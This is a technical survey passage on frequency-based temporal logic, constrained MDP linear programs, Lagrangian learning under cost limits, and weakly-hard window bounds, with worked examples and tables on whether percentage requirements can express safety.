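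A system that meets either the share-of-time or the share-of-runs requirement also meets the expected-share requirement. If almost every run is good at 90% of its positions, the expected share is at least 90%. The same holds if 90% of runs are always good, because those runs alone contribute 90% to the average. A system can meet the expected-share requirement without meeting either of the others. If half of all runs are always good and the other half are good at 80% of positions, the expected share is 90%, but only half of the runs are good at 90% of their positions, and only half are always good.

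The expected share does limit how many runs can be very bad. If the expected share of bad positions is at most 10%, the probability that a run is bad in at least a share c of its positions is at most 0.1/c. So at most 20% of runs can be bad at least half the time, and at most 10% can be bad all the time, a limit that system A reaches. An engineer who can bound only the expected share needs a bound of 0.1% to ensure that at most one run in 1,000 is bad all the time.

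### Long-run averages and the steady-state operator

Well before frequency LTL, de Alfaro (1998) argued in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* that the specification methods of the time could not express properties such as throughput, average response time or mean time between failures. He proposed specifying them with "experiments", small labelled graphs that each describe a pattern of behaviour, such as a request for a resource followed by a grant or a rejection. The system performs an experiment infinitely often, and the specification bounds its average outcome or duration. In the request example, the average is over requests instead of positions, as in the conditional frequency of Tomita and colleagues, so a period without requests does not improve it. De Alfaro's algorithms cover systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices.

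McIver, citing de Alfaro, gives an example of a machine whose average behaviour probabilistic temporal logic cannot describe. At each step, a working machine stays in order either for certain or with probability 2/3, and a broken one recovers either for certain or with probability 1/2. The model does not determine which alternative applies. In the worst case, the lower probabilities always apply. The share of time in order, multiplied by 1/3, then equals the share of time broken, multiplied by 1/2, which puts the share of time in order at 3/5. On average, the machine therefore works at least 3/5 of the time, whichever alternatives apply.

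Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) describes Markov chains in continuous time, where a system stays in each state for a random length of time. Its steady-state operator S bounds the long-run probability of being in certain states. For example, S≥0.9[*good*] requires this probability to be at least 90% for the good states. The probability depends on how long the system spends in each state, not only on how often it visits. If a machine repeatedly works for 99 hours on average and is then broken for one hour on average, half of its visits are to the broken state, but its long-run probability of working is 99%.

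*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* describes the steady-state operator S as similar to G≥p, but the two can differ. Tomita and colleagues point out in their 2011 paper that if every state of the chain can reach every other, the steady-state formula matches the requirement that almost every run has the given frequency. The two requirements also match in a finite chain with states that it eventually leaves for good, as long as there is only one bottom component. Otherwise, S bounds the expected frequency.

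For the machine that starts in *boot*, the share of *ok* is 98.04% on nine runs in ten and 90.9% on the others. The expected share is 0.9 × 98.04% + 0.1 × 90.9%, or about 97.3%. So in *boot*, S≥0.97[*ok*] is true and S≥0.98[*ok*] is false, even though a tenth of runs have a share far below 97% and the rest have a share above 98%.

### A linear program for expected shares

If a controller makes choices, an engineer may want the best strategy that stays within a limit on bad states. An MDP with a reward to maximise and limits on other averages is a *constrained MDP*. The usual way to solve one is a linear program whose variables are the long-run shares of the actions.

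The system with the safe and the risky procedure is a convenient example. Suppose the controller always resets after a failure and always goes on to the next task, so that its only decision is which procedure to use. Let *safe* and *risky* stand for the shares of positions at which it uses each procedure, and let *start*, *done* and *failed* stand for the shares of the other three states. The controller should finish as many tasks as possible while at most 5% of positions are failures:

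maximise *done*, subject to

- *start* = 0.7 · *safe* + *done* + *failed*
- *safe* + *risky* = *start*
- *done* = 0.3 · *safe* + 0.5 · *risky*
- *failed* = 0.5 · *risky*
- *start* + *safe* + *risky* + *done* + *failed* = 1
- *failed* ≤ 0.05, and no share is negative

The first four lines are the flow equations, which balance each state's arrivals and departures as before. Without the limit on failures, this is the classic 1960 program for average rewards.

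With *risky* at its upper limit of 0.1, *safe* is 7/23, or about 0.304, and the system is in *done* at about 14.1% of positions. Dividing each action's share by the total share of its state turns the solution into a strategy. The controller takes the risky procedure with probability 0.1 / 0.404, or about 24.7%, and the safe one otherwise.

| Limit on *failed* | Best share of *done* | Probability of the risky procedure |
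|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| 16.7% or more | 16.7% | 100% |

Each additional percentage point of failures raises the percentage of tasks finished by 5/23, or about 0.22, of a percentage point, and the best strategy fails as often as allowed until the limit reaches 16.7%.

The best memoryless strategy has to randomise here, because "always safe" and "always risky" are the only two without randomisation, and the risky one breaks the limit. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1989 result by Ross that if no strategy of the MDP can lead to more than one bottom component, some optimal strategy uses one action per state plus, in total, at most as many extra actions as there are limits. A controller with memory could avoid randomness by taking the risky procedure on 23 of every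 93 visits to *choice*.

In this example the expected share equals the share of time on almost every run, because the chosen strategy produces a Markov chain with a single bottom component. With several end components, the two can differ, and the program may give wrong answers.

### Why several end components need more care

For system A, the flow equations only require the start state's share to be zero and the other two shares to add up to 1, so the program could report that the system is good 100% of the time. The equations describe how a run can behave once it is inside a loop, but not how likely it is to reach that loop.

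Křetínský's *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (2021) gives a program for any finite MDP that also covers the part of a run before the strategy settles. It has three kinds of variables. For each action a, y(a) is the expected number of times the strategy uses a before it settles, and x(a) is the long-run share of a. For each state s, z(s) is the probability that the run is in s when the strategy settles. P(a, s) is the probability that a leads to s.

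| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| For every state s: (1 if s is the initial state, otherwise 0) + sum over all a of y(a) · P(a, s) = sum over the actions a in s of y(a), plus z(s) | After each arrival, the strategy takes another action or settles |
| The z(s) of all states in maximal end components add up to 1 | The strategy almost surely settles in an end component |
| For every maximal end component, its z(s) and its x(a) have the same sum | The component's long-run share is the probability of settling there |
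| For every state s: sum over all a of x(a) · P(a, s) = sum over the actions a in s of x(a) | Long-run arrivals equal long-run departures |

In system A, the strategy leaves the start state exactly once, so it settles in the good loop with probability 0.9 and in the bad loop with probability 0.1. The shares x are also 0.9 and 0.1, which is correct.

Even a correct solution of the program can be hard to turn into a strategy. Křetínský gives an example with two states, s and t. In s, the controller can stay or move to t, and it can't return from t. Each state must have an expected share of one half. A memoryless strategy that never moves gives s a share of 1, and one that moves with any positive probability almost surely ends up in t and gives t a share of 1. The program's solution is to stay in s forever with probability one half and otherwise move to t. The controller needs one bit of memory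 for this, so that it makes the random choice only once. The example refutes Velasquez's 2019 claim that memoryless strategies are enough.

Dividing each action's share by its state's share, which worked for the risky procedure, fails here. In s, the action "stay" has all of the state's long-run share, so the resulting strategy never moves. Atia and colleagues give a similar example and trace the problem to work by Kallenberg in 1983. They avoid it by restricting the search to strategies whose solutions translate correctly. The simplest class contains the memoryless strategies that use every available action in the parts of the MDP that no action can leave, and that do not settle anywhere else. A wider class can avoid unprofitable actions, which raises the reward substantially in some of their cases. Křetínský objects that the restriction excludes many useful strategies. In the example with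 s and t, every strategy in the simplest class ends up in t.

Atia and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which an agent on three frozen islands has to fish and build a canoe. It starts on the large island and can't return after moving to one of the two small ones. On each small island, it has to spend at least 25% of its time at the logs, at least 5% at the canoe site and at least 10% at the fishing site. These bounds add up to 40%, so the expected shares can only meet them if the agent ends up on each small island with a probability of at least 40%. But each run ends on only one island, so it violates at least three of the six bounds even if the expected shares meet them all.

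A milder form of this problem occurs in Bals and colleagues' example of a robot that must be at home at least 25% of the time and otherwise fight fires. The strategy their tool computes has two disconnected loops. The robot can't stand still, so in one loop it is at home at every other position, and in the other it goes back and forth between the two burning cells. The reported shares, 25% at home and 50% at the fires, are correct only if each loop has probability one half. Half of the runs therefore never return to the fires, and the other half never return home.

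Here a single run can have the right shares, because the robot can walk from one loop to the other and stay longer each time. Bals and colleagues also offer a mode that looks for strategies that settle in a single maximal end component. On the islands, no strategy can give a single run the right shares.

A designer can bound the share of time within each run, instead of the expected share, by applying the bound separately in each end component. Křetínský does this for the frequency of accepting states. For a general bound of 90%, the shares of the good states in every maximal end component must add up to at least 0.9 times the component's total share. System A correctly fails this condition because its bad loop has a total share of 0.1 and no good states. The islands also fail it.

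### Adding an LTL requirement

Křetínský's program also handles LTL. As in the automata method, the first step is to build the product of the MDP with an automaton for the formula. He uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which guesses only once, when it jumps into a part where every letter allows exactly one move. Guesses are normally unsafe in systems with chance, but the available translation from LTL to these automata ensures that the controller can make this one correctly. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state of the automaton. The program then needs only three more conditions:

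1. The shares of all actions outside accepting end components add up to at most 1 − θ, where θ is the required probability of the LTL formula.
2. For every limit on a set of states, the shares of the actions in these states add up to a number within the limit.
3. The average reward, which is the sum of x(a) times the reward of a, is at least the required value.

The LTL condition constrains the share of runs, because the total share of an end component is the probability that a run settles there. The limits on states apply to expected shares. With θ = 0.9, the condition "always good" allows system A but excludes system B, while a 10% limit on the expected share of bad positions allows both.

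Each solution yields a strategy. As in the network service, the strategy may need infinite memory, but finite memory is enough if the designer lets it miss the bounds by a small fixed amount.

The number of variables in the program is polynomial in the size of the product, and limits on states add none. Bals and colleagues tested how much these limits slow the solver down, using a 64 by 64 grid, three LTL formulas and between 10 and 500 limits, each on a different cell. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

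| LTL formula | Solver time with 10 limits | Solver time with 500 limits |
|---|---|---|
| (G F a) or (F G b) | about 1 second | 2.3 seconds |
| (F a) U b | about 9 seconds | about 14 seconds |
| F a and F b and F c | about 6 seconds | about 27 seconds |

With fifty times as many limits, the solver took at most about four and a half times as long, and Bals and colleagues conclude that the number of limits does not restrict users. When the queries also maximised a reward, the commercial solver Gurobi took 80 seconds for the third formula on this grid and the free lp_solve took 161, but lp_solve was more than twice as fast as Gurobi for the other two formulas. These tests measure running time and memory on randomly labelled grids whose probabilities are all known, so they do not show how the strategies perform if the model is wrong.

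### Learning a strategy under a limit

In reinforcement learning, a learner searches for a strategy by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities. It acts, observes the next state and receives a number as its reward. A frequency requirement on states fits this setting easily. If the reward is 1 in every good state and 0 elsewhere, an average reward of at least 0.9 means an expected share of good states of at least 90%. If the learner also has another task, each bad state can carry a penalty of 1, with a limit on the average penalty, such as 0.05 per position.

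Atia and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, which Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan published in 2012. Both are Lagrangian methods. They replace the limit by a price λ on each unit of cost, and the learner maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost. The price rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. A simple version updates the price after every position:

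λ becomes max(0, λ + η · (c − 0.05))

Here c is the cost at that position and η is a small step size.

In the example with the two procedures, the right price is 5/23, which is also the gain in finished tasks per additional failure. "Always risky" is the best strategy at any lower price, and "always safe" is the best at any higher price. A learner that always takes the better of the two therefore switches back and forth as the price moves around 5/23. It spends 30% of positions in risky phases and 70% in safe phases. The overall share of failures is then 0.3 × 1/6 = 5%, exactly the budget, but the strategy in use at any moment has a long-run failure share of either 16.7% or 0%. If training stops during a risky phase and the company deploys the current strategy, failures will be more than three times as frequent as the budget allows. An actor-critic method, like one of the two from 2012, gradually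 adjusts the probabilities of a randomised strategy, so it can in principle settle on the mixture with 24.7% risky attempts.

The learner may break the limit by a wide margin during training without changing the long-run average, which does not depend on any finite prefix of the run. A guarantee for the training period has to bound the number of failures up to each step.

The value of λ provides such a bound as long as λ itself stays bounded. Each position raises λ by at least η · (c − 0.05), so if λ starts at 0, the number of failures in the first n positions is at most 0.05 · n + λ/η, where λ is the value after n positions. Suppose η is 0.001 and λ never exceeds 0.5. Then the number of failures never exceeds the budget of 0.05 · n by more than 500. The share of failures is at most 10% after 10,000 positions and at most 5.05% after a million. The bound holds at every position during learning,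 but λ stays bounded only if the learner responds to a rising λ by failing less. If the learner has not yet found a safe way to act, λ keeps rising and the bound becomes useless.

Both methods from 2012 also assume that, under every strategy, each state can reach every other, which rules out systems like A. A learner that makes a single long run of system A has a 90% chance of never seeing the bad loop. It will estimate the good share as either 100% or 0%, although the expected share is 90%. It would need 29 fresh starts to have a 95% chance of entering the bad loop. Under the 2012 assumption, the share of time on almost every run equals the expected share, so a single run is enough to estimate it.

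Average rewards can also replace an LTL goal. The learner runs the formula's automaton alongside the system and gets a reward of 1 at every accepting state. If a run's average reward is positive, the run visits accepting states infinitely often and so satisfies the formula. Křetínský's proof uses the same link between average reward and acceptance for finite-memory strategies.

But the strategy with the highest average reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state at every tenth position. Another action leads with probability one half to a loop that visits one at every second position, and otherwise to a loop without accepting states. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.25, so the learner prefers the second action, although the first satisfies the formula on all runs and the second on only half. If the model is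 known, the condition on θ in Křetínský's program prevents this, because it limits the probability of settling outside accepting components separately from the reward.

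## Limits on violations in every window of time

A system can satisfy G≥0.95 *met* and still miss a million deadlines in a row, as long as it then recovers for long enough. The expected share has the same weakness. A *window bound* limits how closely violations can follow one another by allowing at most m violations in any k consecutive positions. For example, "at most 1 in any 10" means that after each missed deadline, the system has to meet the next nine. A run w satisfies the bound for a formula φ when, for every position i,

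|{ j : i ≤ j < i + k and wʲ violates φ }| ≤ m

The idea comes from real-time scheduling, which decides when each program on a shared processor runs. In 1995, Moncef Hamdaoui and Parameswaran Ramanathan introduced (m,k)-firm deadlines, under which at least m of any k consecutive jobs must finish on time. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, defined four such constraints. A hard real-time system may never miss a deadline, and a soft one may miss them, usually in an unpredictable way. Bernat and colleagues argued that most systems classed as hard could in fact miss some deadlines, provided that the misses follow a known and predictable pattern. Their four constraints are:

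- at most m misses in any k consecutive jobs
- at least h deadlines met in any k consecutive jobs
- at most m misses in a row
- at least h deadlines met in a row somewhere in any k consecutive jobs

The first two are the same constraint if h = k − m, so papers differ on what m counts. *Efficient System Verification* (Wu and Bai, 2020) uses it for faults, as here, while *From Iteration to System Failure* (Gujarati, Nasri and colleagues, 2019) uses it for successes.

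### Windows and long-run shares

A bound of 1 in 10 implies G≥0.9. If we split the first n positions into blocks of ten, where the last block may be shorter, each block contains at most one violation. There are therefore at most n/10 + 1 violations, and the share of good positions is at least 9/10 − 1/n. Similarly, a bound of m in k implies a long-run share of good positions of at least 1 − m/k. The window bound also limits violations in every finite stretch, so under the 1 in 10 bound, any 1,000 consecutive positions contain at most 100 violations.

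The converse fails, even for runs that meet their deadlines with frequency 1.

| Run | Long-run share of *met* | Most misses in any ten positions |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth deadline missed | 90% | 1 |
| Ten misses in a row, then 990 met, repeated forever | 99% | 10 |
| Two misses in a row, once, and all others met | 100% | 2 |
| A burst of j misses from position 2ʲ on, for j = 1, 2, 3, … | 100% | 10 |

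The last run has only 190 misses among its first million positions, but its bursts of misses keep getting longer, so it violates every window bound with m below k.

Two window bounds with the same proportion can also allow different numbers of consecutive misses. A limit of 10 misses in any 100 attempts allows ten in a row, which a limit of 1 in any 10 forbids. Gujarati and colleagues give the example of a controller that balances an inverted pendulum. The controller acts every 10 milliseconds, and an earlier analysis found that the pendulum remains stable if at least 76.51% of these actions succeed. Requiring 766 successes in any 1,000 actions guarantees that percentage, but it allows 234 failures in a row, and 33 in a row would certainly make the pendulum fall. Gujarati and colleagues suggest adding a short-range bound, such as at least one success in any four actions, or using only the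 stricter bound of four successes in any five.

### An automaton that remembers recent violations

A finite prefix can break a window bound, and no continuation can repair it. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm, which it could never do for G≥p. For a bound of 1 in 10, the monitor needs only a countdown:

1. It starts at 0.
2. At a violation, if the countdown is at 0, the monitor sets it to 9. Otherwise it raises the alarm.
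3. At every other position, the countdown falls by 1 unless it is already at 0.

If a system misses deadlines at positions 3, 13 and 20, the countdown is back at 0 after position 12, so the miss at position 13 is allowed. The countdown is still at 3 at position 20, so the monitor raises the alarm. The corresponding automaton has ten states for the values 0 to 9 and one alarm state.

If m is larger than 1, the automaton has to remember where the last few violations occurred. Apart from the alarm state, it needs "k choose m" states, one for each way of picking m of the last k positions. If fewer than m of these positions are violations, the automaton can fill in imaginary ones at the oldest free positions. These never cause a false alarm, because they leave the window before they could push the count over the limit.

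*Examples*, a documentation page for the program WeaklyHard.jl, shows the automaton for "at least 1 deadline met in any 3", which allows two misses. It has three states, as the formula predicts. For 2 misses in any 300, the formula gives 44,850 states, and *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) gives about 45,000. The next table shows how the number of states grows if the permitted proportion of misses stays at 10%.

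| Bound | States without the alarm state |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 2 in 20 | 190 |
| 5 in 50 | 2,118,760 |
| 10 in 100 | about 1.7 · 10¹³ |

This growth hardly affects a monitor, which is in only one state at a time. For 10 in 100, it can store its state in 44 bits. The growth is a problem for verification and synthesis, which may have to examine all the states.

### Synthesis with the ordinary method

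Unlike a long-run share, a window bound can be written in plain LTL. For 1 in 10, the formula is

G (*missed* → (X *met* and X X *met* and … and X X X X X X X X X *met*))

with nine parts inside the inner brackets. For larger m, a direct formula states that no m + 1 positions within a window are all violations. This takes 1,140 conditions for 2 in 20 and about 1.4 · 10¹⁴ for 10 in 100. An engineer can avoid writing the formula by giving the automaton directly to the automata method, with the alarm state as the set L and all other states as the set K of a single Rabin pair.

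The controller therefore needs only finite memory. Consider again the network service that has to go down for maintenance. Suppose maintenance must happen infinitely often, and at most one position in any ten consecutive positions may be a lost query. After a lost query, the controller delays the next maintenance until at least ten positions later. The service may then be busy with a query and its response, so the next maintenance comes at most 12 positions after the lost query. The controller can do this with a countdown, and every run satisfies the requirement. Under G≥1, by contrast, the gaps between maintenances had to grow without limit.

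The formula φ inside a window bound can be any LTL formula, including one with "until". Synthesis remains decidable even for the φ that makes G>p φ as hard as the Positivity problem. However, a monitor can never detect a violation if φ is F *answer*, because no finite prefix can show that φ fails at any position.

### Controllers that miss deadlines

Control engineers use window bounds because many controllers can tolerate an occasional missing command. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) gives the example of CALLISTO, a reusable rocket that the French, German and Japanese space agencies are developing. Its control algorithms need a lot of computing time, but the paper reports that an occasional missed deadline degrades their performance only negligibly.

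Scheduling experts show that the processor never misses more than m of any k deadlines, and control engineers show that the controlled system tolerates every pattern of misses within this bound. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for the second task, notes that such a bound can support deterministic safety guarantees, whereas a soft deadline allows any number of misses.

In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) carried out the second part for a model of an industrial process. Its controller computes a new command every half second from the current error and the accumulated past error. They compared two ways of handling a late computation. "Kill" discards it, while "Skip-Next" lets it finish in the next period, in which no new computation starts. Until a new command is ready, the actuator either receives a zero command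 or holds the last one.

Each possible outcome of a period, such as a deadline met or missed, has a fixed matrix that multiplies the system's variables. The automaton for the window bound generates all permitted sequences of outcomes. Vreman and colleagues then estimated the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per step that any permitted sequence can cause. If this radius is below 1, disturbances die out under every permitted sequence. The next table shows the lower of their two main upper estimates of the radius for some of the window bounds.

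| Permitted misses | Kill, zero | Kill, hold | Skip-Next, zero | Skip-Next, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.070 | 1.029 | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| 2 in 5 | 1.039 | 1.002 | 0.999 | 1.038 |
| 2 in 6 | 1.007 | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.991 |

A value below 1 proves stability, so the process is stable in all four configurations if it misses at most one deadline in any three. A value above 1 leaves the question open, because all the lower estimates were below 1. With Skip-Next and a zero command, the process is stable under 2 in 6 despite the value of 1.007, because it is stable under 2 in 5, which is a looser bound. For Kill with a zero command, the analysis proves stability for 1 in 3 but not for 2 in 6, although both allow a third of all deadlines to be missed.

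The analysis combines every automaton state with every variable of the control system, so larger automata require larger matrices. For 2 in 6 with Skip-Next, the automaton has 15 states and the control system nine variables, which gives matrices with 135 rows. At this size, the more precise of the two methods already ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes.

### Accumulated time in an interval

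Some technical standards also limit the total duration of violations within a window. Under IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators to the power grid, a generator may raise the voltage above 1.3 times its normal peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total in any one-minute window. The limit is 3 milliseconds for voltages above 1.4 times the normal peak and 1.6 milliseconds for those above 1.7 times. The generator may never raise the voltage above twice the normal peak.

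*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its main example. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of LTL for measured quantities, in which "until" and the operators derived from it have time limits. The paper adds an operator C, which requires a formula to hold for at least a given total time within an interval. The interval form of the 2011 frequency operator by Tomita and colleagues requires a formula to hold for at least a given percentage of the interval. To limit the total time of a violation, a designer requires it to be absent for at least the length of the interval minus that limit. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and the voltage must stay below 1.7 times the normal peak in at least 599,984 of them.

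Chen and colleagues write that STL cannot express such requirements. But their signals consist of discrete samples, so an STL formula could list every permitted combination of samples, just as an LTL formula can for a window bound. Here the new operator makes the formula much shorter. The voltage limit is a bound of 16 in 600,000, for which the automaton would need about 10⁷⁹ states, but a monitor only has to remember when the last 16 violations occurred.

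The logic also measures how much a signal can change before the verdict does. Suppose x must be above 1 at four or more of seven time points, and its values are 2, 3, 4, 7, 10, 0 and 5. The margins are the values minus 1, and the verdict depends on the fourth largest margin, 3. (The paper gives 4, but lowering every value by 3.5 would leave only three points above 1.) The requirement stays true as long as no value changes by 3 or more. Chen and colleagues developed a monitoring algorithm that computes the range of possible margins while the signal is still arriving. They applied it to a small power grid and to an artificial pancreas, where frequent episodes of low blood sugar can be dangerous even if each one is short.

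Verification over large windows needs other methods. Vreman, Pates and Maggio (2022), in *WeaklyHard.jl*, found that existing tools had trouble with systems that rarely miss deadlines, and built a faster one that uses relations between different bounds to save work. In 2026, de Maeyer and colleagues replaced the automaton with a compressed one that accepts every permitted sequence and possibly some others. A control system that is safe under every sequence this automaton accepts is also safe under the original bound. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive, because the dangerous sequence may be one that the bound forbids. They used this method to prove safety for systems on which the best existing tools gave no result.

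### Random failures break every window bound

A scheduler can sometimes guarantee that no window contains more than m misses. Nobody can guarantee this if violations come from random hardware faults or lost messages. Suppose each position is a violation with probability 1%, independently of all others, and the bound is 1 in 10. The probability that a block of ten positions contains two or more violations is

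1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 · 0.01 · 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043

Separate blocks are independent, so the probability that N blocks all satisfy the bound is at most about 0.9957ᴺ, which tends to zero. After 1,000 blocks it is below 1.5%. The run therefore breaks the bound with probability 1, although its long-run share of good positions is 99%. The same argument works for any m below k and any positive failure probability, because every block has some chance of consisting entirely of violations.

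We can also compute how long this takes on average. Let p be the failure probability. The first violation comes after 1/p positions on average, and the average distance from each violation to the next is also 1/p. The bound breaks when the distance is nine or less, which has the probability a = 1 − (1 − p)⁹. On average this takes 1/a distances, so the expected number of positions until the bound breaks is

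(1/p) · (1 + 1/a)

For a bound of 1 in 3, the exponent is 2 instead of 9. With p = 0.1, the formula gives 62.63, the same value that Gujarati and colleagues obtain by another method. The next table shows the formula's results for a bound of 1 in 10 and a controller that acts 100 times per second.

| Failure probability | Long-run share of good positions | Expected positions until the bound breaks | Expected time |
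|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1,256 | 13 seconds |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 112,556 | 19 minutes |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 11.1 million | 31 hours |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 1.1 · 10¹¹ | 35 years |

All four systems satisfy G≥0.9 with probability 1 and the window bound with probability 0. A synthesis algorithm that maximises the probability of the window bound is useless for such systems, because that probability is 0 for every controller, whether the controller fails within seconds or lasts for decades.

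The expected time until the alarm does distinguish them. Gujarati and colleagues compute it by running a monitor alongside a Markov chain that models the failures, and finding the expected number of steps until the monitor reaches its alarm state. In their example, a control loop runs 100 times per second and each iteration fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If a single failed iteration counted as a failure of the whole system, the system would fail after 10⁸ seconds on average, or about three years. If the system tolerates one failed iteration in any four consecutive iterations, the average is about 10 billion years.

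That figure depends on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that one failed iteration in a thousand is immediately followed by another, for example because both have the same cause. The bound then breaks after about a thousand failures, or roughly 3,200 years. The repairable machine from the section on Markov chains shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Half of its failures last more than one step, and these break a bound of 1 in 10 at their second step. Starting in working order, the machine breaks the bound after about 195 steps on average. With independent failures at the same long-run rate of 1/51, this would take about 363 steps.

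Gujarati and colleagues also give an approximation for independent failures and a single window bound, because the growth of the automaton limits their exact methods when windows are large. The approximation never overestimates the expected time until the bound is violated. In their experiments, it was within a factor of two of the exact value wherever they could compute both.

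## Does a percentage express a safety requirement?

Random failures eventually break every window bound, whereas a system can keep failing at random and still satisfy G≥0.9. This tolerance suits a video stream, but it is less clear that it suits a train's brakes, where a single violation can kill people. The case against using percentages for such requirements has four premises:

1. No finite part of a run can break a percentage requirement, so nobody can observe a breach.
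2. The requirement counts all violations alike, however serious they are.
3. The violations it allows can all come in one stretch.
4. A controller with another goal has reason to commit as many violations as the requirement allows.

### No monitor can report a breach

The first premise depends on the difference between safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", such as two threads holding the same lock. If a run violates it, the violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired later. A liveness property requires some "good thing", such as the end of a computation. Whatever the system has done so far, some continuation still satisfies the property.

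Any frequency-globally requirement that at least one run satisfies is a liveness property:

1. Let v be a run that satisfies the requirement, and let u be any finite sequence of positions.
2. The run that consists of u followed by v also satisfies it, because a finite prefix does not affect a long-run share.
3. So every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies the requirement, which is the definition of liveness.

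The second line proves more than the definition requires, since any run that satisfies the property still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added at the start. Alpern and Schneider call this stronger property absolute liveness. The requirement that every request eventually gets an answer is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A run with no requests or answers satisfies it, but no longer does if a request is added at the start.

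Alpern and Schneider also show that the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the one that all sequences satisfy. A percentage requirement that some run violates is therefore never a safety property. A monitor that raised an alarm could be wrong, however many deadlines the system has missed. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* describe liveness properties as violated only in "infinite time". A monitor cannot confirm that the run satisfies the requirement either, because the negation of a frequency formula is another frequency formula and the same argument applies to it.

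A monitor can still display the share so far. An operator who assumes that failures will continue at the same rate can use it to estimate the long-run share, but an alarm based on that estimate is only as reliable as the assumption.

In frequency-until logic, a requirement on the share of time up to an event can be a safety property, unlike a requirement on the share over the whole infinite run. For example, the logic can require that at every inspection, the machine has been down for less than 5% of the time so far. A single inspection with too much downtime violates this requirement permanently.

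### Serious and trivial violations count the same

A frequency-globally formula classifies each position as good or bad. If *ok* is false both when a train brakes a tenth of a second late and when it does not brake at all, G≥0.99 *ok* counts the two failures equally.

A designer could instead weight failures by severity and limit the long-run average weight. For example, late braking could have a weight of 1 and a complete brake failure a weight of 1,000. The system could then have one more complete failure for every 1,000 fewer times it brakes late. Such a trade does not always make sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes minor failures, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, from catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit or too great to compare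 with it.

A bound on the long-run average penalty cannot rule out a catastrophe that happens only once, however large its finite penalty. A penalty of a billion adds 10⁹/n to the average over the first n positions, which tends to zero as n grows.

### The whole allowance in one stretch

A requirement of 99.9% allows an average of 86.4 seconds of violation per day, which is about 8.8 hours per year or 3.7 days per decade. These violations need not be spread out. If a system fails throughout its first day, its share of violation-free time reaches 99.9% after 999 good days, but G≥0.999 sets no deadline for this.

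Contracts often limit outages over a fixed period instead. Avižienis and colleagues mention the AAS, an American air traffic control project whose original contract allowed only 3 seconds of complete outage per year. A new contract in 1994 raised this to 5 minutes, or about 99.999% availability. They cite the original limit as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, which can raise a project's cost until it fails. The customer can check a yearly limit after a year, though all five minutes of outage may still come at once.

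In their 2012 paper, Bollig and colleagues suggest studying a "no credit" variant of frequency-until, in which a position may violate the formula only if enough earlier positions have satisfied it. With a bound of 99.9%, a system could then no longer begin with an outage. But after a year without violations it could fail for 8.8 hours in a row, and after ten years for 88 hours. So the variant prevents a system from failing first and making up for it later, but the longer the system runs without failing, the longer the outage it is allowed, without limit. A window bound prevents both. If a system may fail for at most 86 seconds in any 24 hours, that limit stays the same however long it has run without failing.

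### Controllers that use up their allowance

The fourth premise held in the system with the safe and the risky procedure, where the best strategy failed as often as the limit allowed. The algorithms for frequency LTL have no second goal, but nothing in them favors strategies that stay below the limit. For the network service, any maintenance share up to 10% satisfies the inequalities for G≥0.95, and a solver may return any of these solutions.

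*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) also provides evidence, from reinforcement learning under a cost limit. It describes simulated robots that should move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the speed limit costs 1, and the budget limits the average total cost per episode, where an episode is one attempt of limited length. If episodes have 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 corresponds to requiring that at least 97.5% of steps, averaged over many episodes, stay within the speed limit. A learner can therefore meet the budget with no violations in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 violations in each of the other ten. Its average cost is only 10, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. A learning method that uses only the average cost cannot distinguish this learner from one that has ten violations in every episode.

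*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares learning methods that limit only the average cost with methods that do not rely on the average alone. The next table gives the results for a simulated car task, apparently with a budget of 25 per episode.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 11.3 | 9.4 | 13.0% |
| UCP, average cost only | 12.0 | 20.5 | 34.7% |
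| UCP-NR | 10.6 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| UCP-NR, average cost only | 13.5 | 26.6 | 43.5% |

The two methods that limit only the average cost used 82% and 106% of the budget and earned more reward than the other two, which used 38% and 8%. These results come from one simulated task, but they fit the premise, since violations increased reward and the learners committed about as many as the average allowed.

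One of the average costs is slightly above the budget. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, approximation and sampling errors can cause this, and the constrained methods it describes do not guarantee that every run is safe. The survey also mentions budgets that discount costs over time, so later violations count less. A long-run share has the opposite bias, since finitely many early violations do not affect it.

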